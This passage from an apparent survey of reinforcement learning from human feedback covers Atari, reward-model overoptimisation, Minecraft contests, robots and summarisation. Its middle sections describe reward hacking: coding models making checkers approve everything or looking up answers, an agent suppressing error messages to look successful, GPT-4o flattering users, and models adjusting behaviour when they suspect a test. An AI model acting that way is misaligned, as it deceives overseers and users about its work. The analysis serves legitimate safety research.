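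Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent that starts from random play almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so a judge comparing its clips has no reason to prefer one over another. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in either game. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and the shortest labelling schedule outperformed agents with all 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

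The expert's recordings could also hold an agent back, as in Enduro, where the expert played poorly and agents did better without them. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made agents worse than imitation alone until the researchers also generated labels automatically, by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any clip of the agent's early play.

The table compares two groups of agents that had the same demonstrations. One group also had automatic labels and the full schedule of synthetic labels, while the other had the game's own reward.

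| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | Game's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

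The learned reward did better than the game's reward in two games and worse in seven. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the judge saw less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the game's reward covered all of it.

The gap in Seaquest shows a limit of comparisons. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. Bringing divers up is worth far more than shooting enemies, but a comparison records only which clip is better. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The researchers had also replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and the agent more than made up for it by staying underwater and shooting.

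### Reward pits

In a separate set of runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning provided the labels. Their labels produced better results than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. The results were similar in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Careless mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors chose the wrong clip 5–10% of the time, but when the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, the agent performed much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that the contractors, trying to help, tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model then rewarded the agent for setting off that way, and the agent repeated the movement without getting anywhere. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps reward pits.

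In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. The game itself does not take points off for dying. In Pong and Breakout the contractors valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball drop and making an easy hit after the restart.

Each of these judgements is sensible for a clip of under two seconds. The problem arises when they are added up over a long game, as it did when Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went round in circles. Christiano and colleagues' success in Enduro, where people rewarded progress towards overtaking, therefore looks partly like luck with the choice of game, because moving forward is nearly always right in a race.

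### What happens when the labels stop

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent whose reward model was still learning, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

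The labels behind these reward models were synthetic, so human error was not the cause. One weakness was timing, since the predicted reward usually tracked the score well over 1,000 steps but less exactly over 25. For example, if a model gives the reward a moment before the agent picks up a treasure, the agent might hover next to the treasure and never touch it.

The normal procedure corrected such loopholes without special intervention. Once an exploit took up a noticeable share of the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, the judge marked it down, and the next update removed the gain. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily when labels were noisy.

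Christiano and colleagues had already seen an agent in Pong go wrong when all its labels came from the start of training. The newer result is more worrying, because the frozen reward models had learned from labels spread over a whole successful run. They were good enough for the agent trained alongside them but failed when another agent optimised against them from a new starting point. This supports Christiano and colleagues' conclusion that people have to keep giving feedback. In the runs with contractors, about 1.2 million steps still passed between batches of labels, a delay that does no harm in a game.

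### How fast the gains run out

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect on language models. Paying people to judge the true quality of the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored the answers.

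They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n,

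KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the true reward R, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first under best-of-n, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. Both depend on the reward model. The table works through best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

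| Answers per question, n | KL | d | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Beyond it, raising the predicted reward further makes the answers worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

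Ordinary noise would not produce such a peak. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero, then

expected true reward = predicted reward × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of any predicted gain is real, so a higher prediction still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the reward model makes a particular kind of error on answers unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

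Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. The researchers tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable agents are no better at finding a reward model's errors. They also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward.

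The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. If people relabel k times along the way, each round covers a distance of d/k, and the total becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This prediction agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, but Gao and colleagues derived it from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

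The "true" reward in these curves is a large reward model's score, not human judgement. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers and an answer about a tornado from 100. The large model scored the tornado answer much lower than the sponge, which is the expected pattern. But when the small model chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one about a pothole, which the large model scored slightly above the sponge. The experiment measures how far one model drifts from another, so it doesn't detect mistakes that the large model shares with the people who trained it, or new ones of its own.

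Later work has extended the curves without removing that weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and reports the same rise and fall, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In a simplified setting they proved that

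gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Optimising much beyond K ≈ ln(pM) gains nothing and risks a decline. Extra labels also help very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Curves of this shape fitted their experiments closely, but a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and the researchers selected among existing answers instead of training a policy.

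The slow growth applies to labels collected in advance. Ibarz and colleagues' learned reward did better when people labelled the agent's current behaviour during training, which suggests that the timing of labels can matter more than their number.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A learned reward can also fail even when it correctly predicts people's reactions. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

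OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

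Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the flattery, because it measured roughly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased. By 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

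OpenAI said in an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". More thumbs-up data would not have fixed this. Fresh labels repaired the Atari agents because the judge could tell that an exploit was bad, but users who enjoy being agreed with will keep giving agreeable answers a thumbs-up.

### Rewarding the appearance of success

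People also approve of the wrong behaviour when they see only part of what happened. In the classic example, OpenAI's simulated robot hand moved between an object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Suppose people judge a coding agent from a screen that shows its finished program and any error messages. One method produces a correct program 80% of the time and displays an error the rest of the time. Another produces a correct program only 60% of the time but suppresses every error message, so it always looks successful on the screen. People comparing the two call a tie four times out of five and otherwise prefer the second. A reward model that fits these answers perfectly will reward the agent for hiding its errors, even though it then writes fewer correct programs.

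Labellers need better evidence to catch these failures, such as the results of running the program on new inputs, or the lines OpenAI added to help people judge depth when rating the robot hand. More careful labelling or a larger reward model would not help, because the failures don't show on the screen. But strong training pressure pushes the agent towards cases where nobody suspects that evidence is missing.

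### Coded checks have the same problem

A software test also covers only part of what a program does, so an agent can pass by handling only the tested inputs or by tampering with the test. Current models often exploit their scores on purpose, unlike the boat that circled in a lagoon, which did so by accident.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects recent cases. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by a Claude model at programming tasks with automatic tests. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found an existing solution instead of working one out. These were evaluations, not training runs, but a reward based on the same tests would have been just as high for a solution the model looked up as for one it worked out.

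Other cases come from training. Rogero quotes step-by-step reasoning in which OpenAI models, working on programming tasks, planned to make a checking function approve everything. Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably prevent this. In 2025 tests by the evaluator METR, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and with one that included such a request.

Learning to cheat on a reward can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes the abstract of an Anthropic paper in which researchers told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. According to the abstract, the model learned to cheat there and also began to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. RLHF on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but the bad behaviour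 persisted in more complex tasks. Human feedback that covered only one kind of situation therefore did not repair the damage done by a faulty coded reward.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites some that found they generally do and one that found the opposite. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a more recent report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

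Christiano is less reassured, and in November 2026 warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field connects the warning to systems learning to game the process that grades them. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* Christiano's point that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. The warning applies to both human judges and coded checks. A falling rate of cheating is reassuring only if the models behave the same way when they do not suspect a test.

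### Which failures are easier to find and repair

The learned reward rises whether the agent is improving at the task or exploiting flaws in the reward, so detecting reward hacking requires a second source of information. Ibarz and colleagues had the game score, so they could see it fall while the learned reward rose. There is no such score for a backflip or a helpful conversation.

Continued labelling partly fills this gap because people have to look at the agent's current behaviour to label each new batch of comparisons. A coded reward doesn't require this regular inspection, so an engineer can train against a flawed one for weeks without looking at any of the agent's attempts.

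Once someone has found a problem, a coded check is usually easier to diagnose than a reward model. An engineer can read the check, reproduce the cheat and confirm that a new version blocks it. With a reward model, the engineer has only millions of weights to inspect. An occasional exception is a flaw with a conspicuous symptom. For example, several ChatGPT versions began to mention goblins and gremlins all the time. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality that gave higher scores to answers with such creatures in them.

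Learned rewards, however, are often easier to repair. A judge who sees an agent hovering by a treasure only has to prefer the other clip, without knowing why the reward model overrated the behaviour. With a hand-designed reward, an engineer has to understand each loophole and close it by hand, and the agent may then find another. When Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands their agents had used to look up answers online, the agents tried others.

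That advantage disappears when the judges are the source of the error. Flattery pleases the judges who should penalise it, and a hidden failure looks like a success to everyone who sees the same screen. These failures are the hardest to notice, and more feedback of the same kind reinforces them. A coded check can catch some of them, for instance by running a program that only looked finished. Conversely, a person who reads the agent's work can notice that it rewrote a test, which a coded check would accept.

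## Whether human feedback is enough in complex games and on robots

A person can judge a robot's gait from a one- or two-second clip, but building a house in Minecraft takes an experienced player about six and a half minutes, or 7,800 steps at the game's 20 steps a second. A two-second clip from the middle might show the player placing a plank, which isn't enough to judge whether the house is good.

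Complex tasks are difficult for reasons besides their length. Success may be so rare that an untrained agent never does anything worth rewarding, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents without demonstrations. A scene may contain dozens of objects that people can ask for or arrange in many ways. The agent may also see only part of its surroundings. To lead a cow into a pen, for example, it has to remember where it last saw the cow. GUIDE's small mazes also hid their targets, but a program detected when the agent had found one.

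### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 set four tasks in Minecraft and supplied no reward function. The proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), says the organisers picked tasks whose rewards they expected to be hard to code.

| Task | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a natural cave, without digging down to it | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
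| Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

Agents saw the screen and used the game's ordinary controls. Teams could use any method and had recordings of people doing the tasks. When the organisers retrained the leading entries to check them, they allowed a total of four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback across all four tasks. Judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better.

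None of the top teams in 2021 used the live feedback, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the system built by the winning team, KAIROS. People labelled 81,888 images with what they showed, such as a cave, a wall in the way or animals inside a pen, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. Another network learned to navigate by imitating the recordings. Engineers wrote the rules for how the agent should act on what it recognised, and hard-coded the sequences of key presses that did most of the building. The program estimated its position from its own key presses, at 0.216 metres per frame of walking, and lost track whenever it walked into an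 obstacle.

The second-placed team used imitation alone and scored almost the same as KAIROS. The third-placed team planned to follow Ibarz and colleagues' method but ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it used automatic labels instead. These ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model trained on these labels predicted more than 80% of them correctly, but training the agent on it made no visible difference, so the team submitted only the part trained by imitation. This is weak evidence against human feedback, because the labels contained no judgement of how well the agent had done the task.

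### The second contest

In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a large model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft by imitating people in videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results as ratings computed from the judges' choices, where zero is the average rating.

| Entrant | Method | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | Human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
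| GoUp, 1st | Scripts, image detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, 2nd | Copying what people did in the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| voggite, 3rd | Imitation, with some hand-coded triggers | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS, 9th | Imitation plus a reward model trained on human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt, 11th | Imitation and reward modelling from comparisons | −0.38 |
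| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp built its houses from hard-coded routines for pillars, walls and doors. Its scripts worked best on the parts of a task that a programmer could define. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset drawn from the contests, shows that GoUp came closer to the human players in how often it made a waterfall than in how well it placed or photographed it. No agent outperformed people on any quality the judges rated.

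The two teams whose methods were closest to RLHF, KAIROS and KABasalt, scored about the same as plain imitation. KAIROS had won the year before with hand-written rules. But their approach had little chance in this contest, because the retraining ran on one modest graphics card and KABasalt had to spend much of its effort just getting reinforcement learning software to work with VPT.

Human time was also limited. The final judging took 273 hours for 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each, though the judges also had to answer detailed questions and justify their choices. At that pace, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons for all four tasks. Teams could have asked for quicker judgements of shorter clips, but a short clip of house building doesn't show the finished house. The results suggest that a few hours of comparisons add little to imitation on such tasks, but they don't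 show what a few thousand hours would add. No leading team reported training an agent on judgements without demonstrations.

### Five million marks in a simulated house

DeepMind tried something much nearer that scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), where a person and an agent share a simulated house full of toys, furniture and food. The person asks questions or gives instructions in ordinary English, such as to put the tissue roll in the bath, and the agent moves, handles objects and replies.

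The team first trained an agent to imitate people playing the agent's part. Raters then watched recordings and marked wherever they saw progress towards the current goal or a clear mistake. Picking up the right object was progress, while dropping it on the floor or walking into the wrong room was a mistake. The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. The episodes total some 30,000 hours of interaction, with at least one person taking part throughout.

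Abramson and colleagues chose marks because comparisons work badly here. Two free-form episodes may take place in different rooms with different requests, so asking which went better is like comparing apples with oranges. They compared moments within one episode instead. The reward model gives each moment t a utility U(t), based on everything seen and said so far. Christiano and colleagues' formula for pairs of clips then turns the utilities of two moments into a probability that the later one is better. Training raises this probability if a rater marked progress between the two moments and lowers it if the rater marked a mistake. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

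r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the utility rises from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, falls to 0.3 when the agent drops it, returns to 1 when the agent picks it up again and reaches 2 when the roll is in the bath. The rewards are the changes in utility, 1, −0.7, 0.7 and 1, which add up to 2. Without discounting, a direct route would also earn 2, so the agent gains nothing by dropping and retrieving objects. Potential-based rewards remove the incentive for detours in the same way.

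The reward model learned from the marks, from imitating people, and from artificial mistakes, which the team made by, for example, pairing recorded behaviour with the wrong instruction. The agent then practised in recreated episodes, with the original person's instructions played back at their original times, and kept imitating human recordings throughout.

In live sessions, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time. That was about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role and significantly higher than the rate for the agent trained only by imitation. On a test where agents had to put one object next to another, imitation had stopped improving, and adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters, so the gain did not come from a bigger network. Improvements were larger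 for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

New feedback improved the agent further. For requests to build a tower, the team collected 55,000 episodes with the imitating agent and trained it on the feedback, then collected 66,000 more with the improved agent and trained again. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on that task.

Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent on coded rewards for six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up, which shows that six scripts cover little of ordinary conversation. The result is weaker evidence about coded rewards in general, because the agent with the learned reward had also practised on a far wider range of requests.

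The house is complex mainly because of its variety. People gave an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute session, so a typical task lasted less than a minute and a half. The researchers expect longer goals to be harder, because raters mark what looks good or bad at the moment. For example, an agent could learn never to take apart a crooked tower, even when it must rebuild the tower to finish the task.

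They also did not test whether judgements could train an agent from scratch. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), an earlier report on the project, had called reinforcement from human interaction alone infeasible for an agent that starts out behaving at random, unless people could interact with it fast enough and on an enormous scale. People are also more willing to keep playing with an agent that already behaves somewhat sensibly.

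### Correcting a robot while it learns

Real robots cannot practise for thousands of hours at many times normal speed. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that gets around this limit by having a person take over whenever the robot goes wrong. Training for one task, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, goes as follows.

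1. An operator steers the arm to produce about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes.
2. A neural network learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. It supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. If it makes mistakes, the operator collects more examples.
3. The operator demonstrates the whole task 20 to 30 times.
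4. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes control with a 3D mouse for a few moments and then lets go.
5. The learning algorithm draws half of each batch of experience from demonstrations and corrections, and half from a store of everything that happened in training. The operator steps in less and less as the robot improves.

People define success through labels and show the robot how to achieve it through demonstrations and corrections. For grasping tasks, engineers also code a small penalty for opening and closing the gripper needlessly.

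The robots used for comparison in the table imitated people. On the first four tasks, they had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections. On the last two tasks, which happen too fast for anyone to correct, they had 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
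| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 and 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 and 3.8 |

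Each success rate comes from 100 trials. The imitation policies were trained on similar human data for the first four tasks, so the difference there must come largely from reinforcement learning on the success signal. The robot could try movements nobody had shown it and keep those that worked. It also became faster without a separate reward for speed, because discounting makes earlier success worth more.

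Luo and colleagues are among the few to have removed the demonstrations and corrections, leaving only the reward. Success fell to 0% on all three tasks they tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, robots succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task and 100% on the object-flipping task.

This is the closest any of these robot experiments comes to testing human judgement alone, and it failed completely. But the judgement was as sparse as it could be. A robot moving at random never fits a dashboard, so it never received a reward to learn from, and even a perfect coded success detector would not have helped. The test shows that human judgements of success are not enough, but not whether people could have trained the robot by comparing clips or marking progress from the start.

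### Removing the supervisor

HIL-SERL needs a person at the controls for an hour or more per task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that people get tired, react at uneven speeds and cost too much for longer training. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces human corrections with rules based on a single demonstration.

A window slides along the demonstrated path as the robot works. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the nearest point in the window, and that point isn't behind the arm, a motion planner brings it back to within half a centimetre. If the arm stops making progress near the object, it retreats to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. These rules switch off once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, so that it can improve on the demonstration.

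In one test, the robot learned from a demonstration that took 99 steps to insert a plug, and it came to do the task in 54. AutoSERL's discount factor of 0.97 makes a success worth almost four times as much when it comes 45 steps earlier.

The robots succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each of six tasks. The table shows how long training took to reach that level.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
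| Insert a USB plug | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Insert a power plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Open a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Given the same time as AutoSERL, an older system with 20 demonstrations and no interventions succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts with the USB plug, six with the correction tape and none on the other four tasks. Interventions during practice clearly mattered, but on these tasks a person did not have to provide them.

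The tasks suit the rules, however, because each involves one held object and one target, and in these comparisons everything started in the same place every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path cannot teach recovery from many kinds of failure. When they kept the sliding window but removed the recovery rule, the robot learned less well than with no interventions, because the window could guide it into positions where it got stuck. AutoSERL automates the human help that shows a robot what to do, but people still defined the goal by judging whether each attempt had succeeded and annotating the rewards by hand.

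Other researchers still rely on a person during training. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, starts each of five tasks with 20 demonstrations and continues with live corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes such systems for using reinforcement learning to learn a whole task at once instead of dividing it into stages.

### Rewards for progress on long tasks

A success signal becomes less useful as tasks get longer, because a robot that fumbles the last fold of a towel gets the same 0 as one that never picks the towel up. Mao and colleagues instead used a learned measure of progress for their towel-folding robot. Their reward model predicts the annotators' progress labels from video and the positions of the arms. A second output detects a finished task. By counting backwards from the finish, the system turns the predictions into a progress curve P that ends at 1 and can dip when the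 robot makes a mistake. Each stretch of behaviour then gets a score:

gain = (progress at the end − progress at the start) × (length of this episode / average length)

The last factor corrects for the steeper curves of short episodes. The training weights range from 0 for the worst stretches to 1 for the best, and a stretch with an average gain gets 0.5.

The robot imitates its recordings according to these weights. It does not practise by trial and error, so people's judgements are used to choose among behaviours that people mostly supplied themselves. The data consisted of 972 episodes, or 20 hours, of which 809 were expert demonstrations and 163 showed people correcting errors. The robot succeeded far more often than it did with plain imitation, and it folded 32 towels an hour instead of 18. This is strong evidence that progress labels help a robot use mixed recordings, but it comes from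 one task and involves no exploration.

The table sets out what each system learned from.

| System | Judgements by people | Code | Demonstrations and corrections | Judgements tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp, BASALT 2022 | Labels on images | Scripts for building and for choosing the next step | Imitation for moving around | No |
| KAIROS, BASALT 2022 | Comparisons of videos | No coded task reward | Contest recordings and VPT | No |
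| Abramson and colleagues | 5.1 million marks | Artificial mistakes for the reward model | Imitation before and during training | No |
| HIL-SERL | Images of success and failure | Gripper penalty on some tasks | 20–30 demonstrations, usually with corrections | Yes, with 0% success on three tasks |
| AutoSERL | Success or failure of attempts | Rules for intervening | One demonstration | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Progress labels | Formula for weighting the recordings | 972 recorded episodes | No |

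### Agents trained on coded rewards

The strongest game-playing agents learned from a reward that doesn't require human judgement. Abramson and colleagues cite DeepMind's programs for Go and StarCraft II, which reached the level of the best human players, as examples of what is possible when the reward is precise and easy to compute. StarCraft II has long matches, many units and a mostly hidden map, so these features alone do not make reinforcement learning fail. Each match had a clear winner, and the program could play an enormous number of matches in a simulator. None of the agents in this section that were trained on human judgements has mastered a game of that length.

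The 2016 Go program and the StarCraft II program also began by imitating human games, although AlphaZero later learned Go without them. The need for demonstrations is therefore not a weakness specific to human feedback. Demonstrations solve the problem of agents rarely succeeding early in training, which also arises with a coded reward for winning.

In BASALT's introductory track, agents had to obtain a diamond shovel in Minecraft, and code rewarded them for each new item on the way to it. Milani and colleagues note that one version of VPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned with a similar coded reward, finds diamonds in 20% of its attempts. In *BEDD*, they warn that many earlier claims to have solved Minecraft's diamond task relied on giving the agent the full state of the game, restricting its actions or simplifying the world.

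Walking robots also usually learn in simulators, where a program can read their speed and posture exactly. Coded rewards work well there for simpler robots but less well for humanoids. In the tests described earlier, humanoids often failed at harder tasks or moved unnaturally.

Coded rewards work best when a program can recognise success and the agent can easily practise many times, even in a complicated environment. In Minecraft, a program with access to the map could check whether a pen is closed and holds two cows, but even a complete map would not be enough to determine whether a waterfall is beautiful.

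## Whether human feedback is enough for large language models

No program can reliably tell whether a summary is good, a reply is helpful or a Minecraft waterfall is beautiful. Developers therefore trained language models on people's judgements, and chatbots are now the largest case of such judgements replacing a coded reward. The method also suits text better than games and robots, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the judgements.

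### One reply as a whole episode

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Each token is an action, and the state is the post plus the summary so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker, and the reward model then gives one number for the whole summary. The discount factor is 1.

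A labeller can read such an episode from start to finish in seconds, so each judgement can cover a complete summary. This avoids the problem that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari, where contractors rewarded promising movements that led nowhere, because that problem came from adding up judgements of short clips.

Training also starts from a capable model. Stiennon and colleagues' models had already learned to predict text and then to imitate human-written summaries, so labellers had something to compare even in the first attempts. An untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge gives a judge nothing to compare. Human writing gave the language models a starting point, as demonstrations did for the robots, so the success of RLHF on language models does not show that judgements alone could train an agent from scratch.

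Finally, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The full reward for a summary y of a post x is

R = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. If β is 0.1 and training has made a summary 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. The penalty keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to score, which limits over-optimisation.

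The policy that maximises this reward has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose two summaries start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the higher-scoring summary should end up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. A summary that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero. Training therefore shifts probability among things the model can already write. This makes exploration much easier, but it also makes the result depend heavily on what the model knew beforehand.

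Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relation in reverse. Because the policy's probabilities imply a reward, a program can fit the policy to people's comparisons without training a reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DPO is simpler and often strong, but carefully tuned reinforcement learning can beat it on harder preferences, especially when the model needs to try new responses of its own. Such exploration still matters for language models, although it is easier in text.

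### Human preference against a word-overlap score

Unlike most language tasks, summarisation has a standard coded score. ROUGE measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "My dog ate my essay", then "My essay ate my dog" shares every word with it, and "A pet destroyed the assignment" shares none.

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and trained reward models on them. They then tested ROUGE and the reward models with best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and labellers compared the highest-scoring one with the post author's own summary. As the number of summaries grew, the rate at which labellers preferred the highest-scoring one peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, under ROUGE than under any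 of three reward models, one of which was trained on only about three-quarters as many comparisons as the others.

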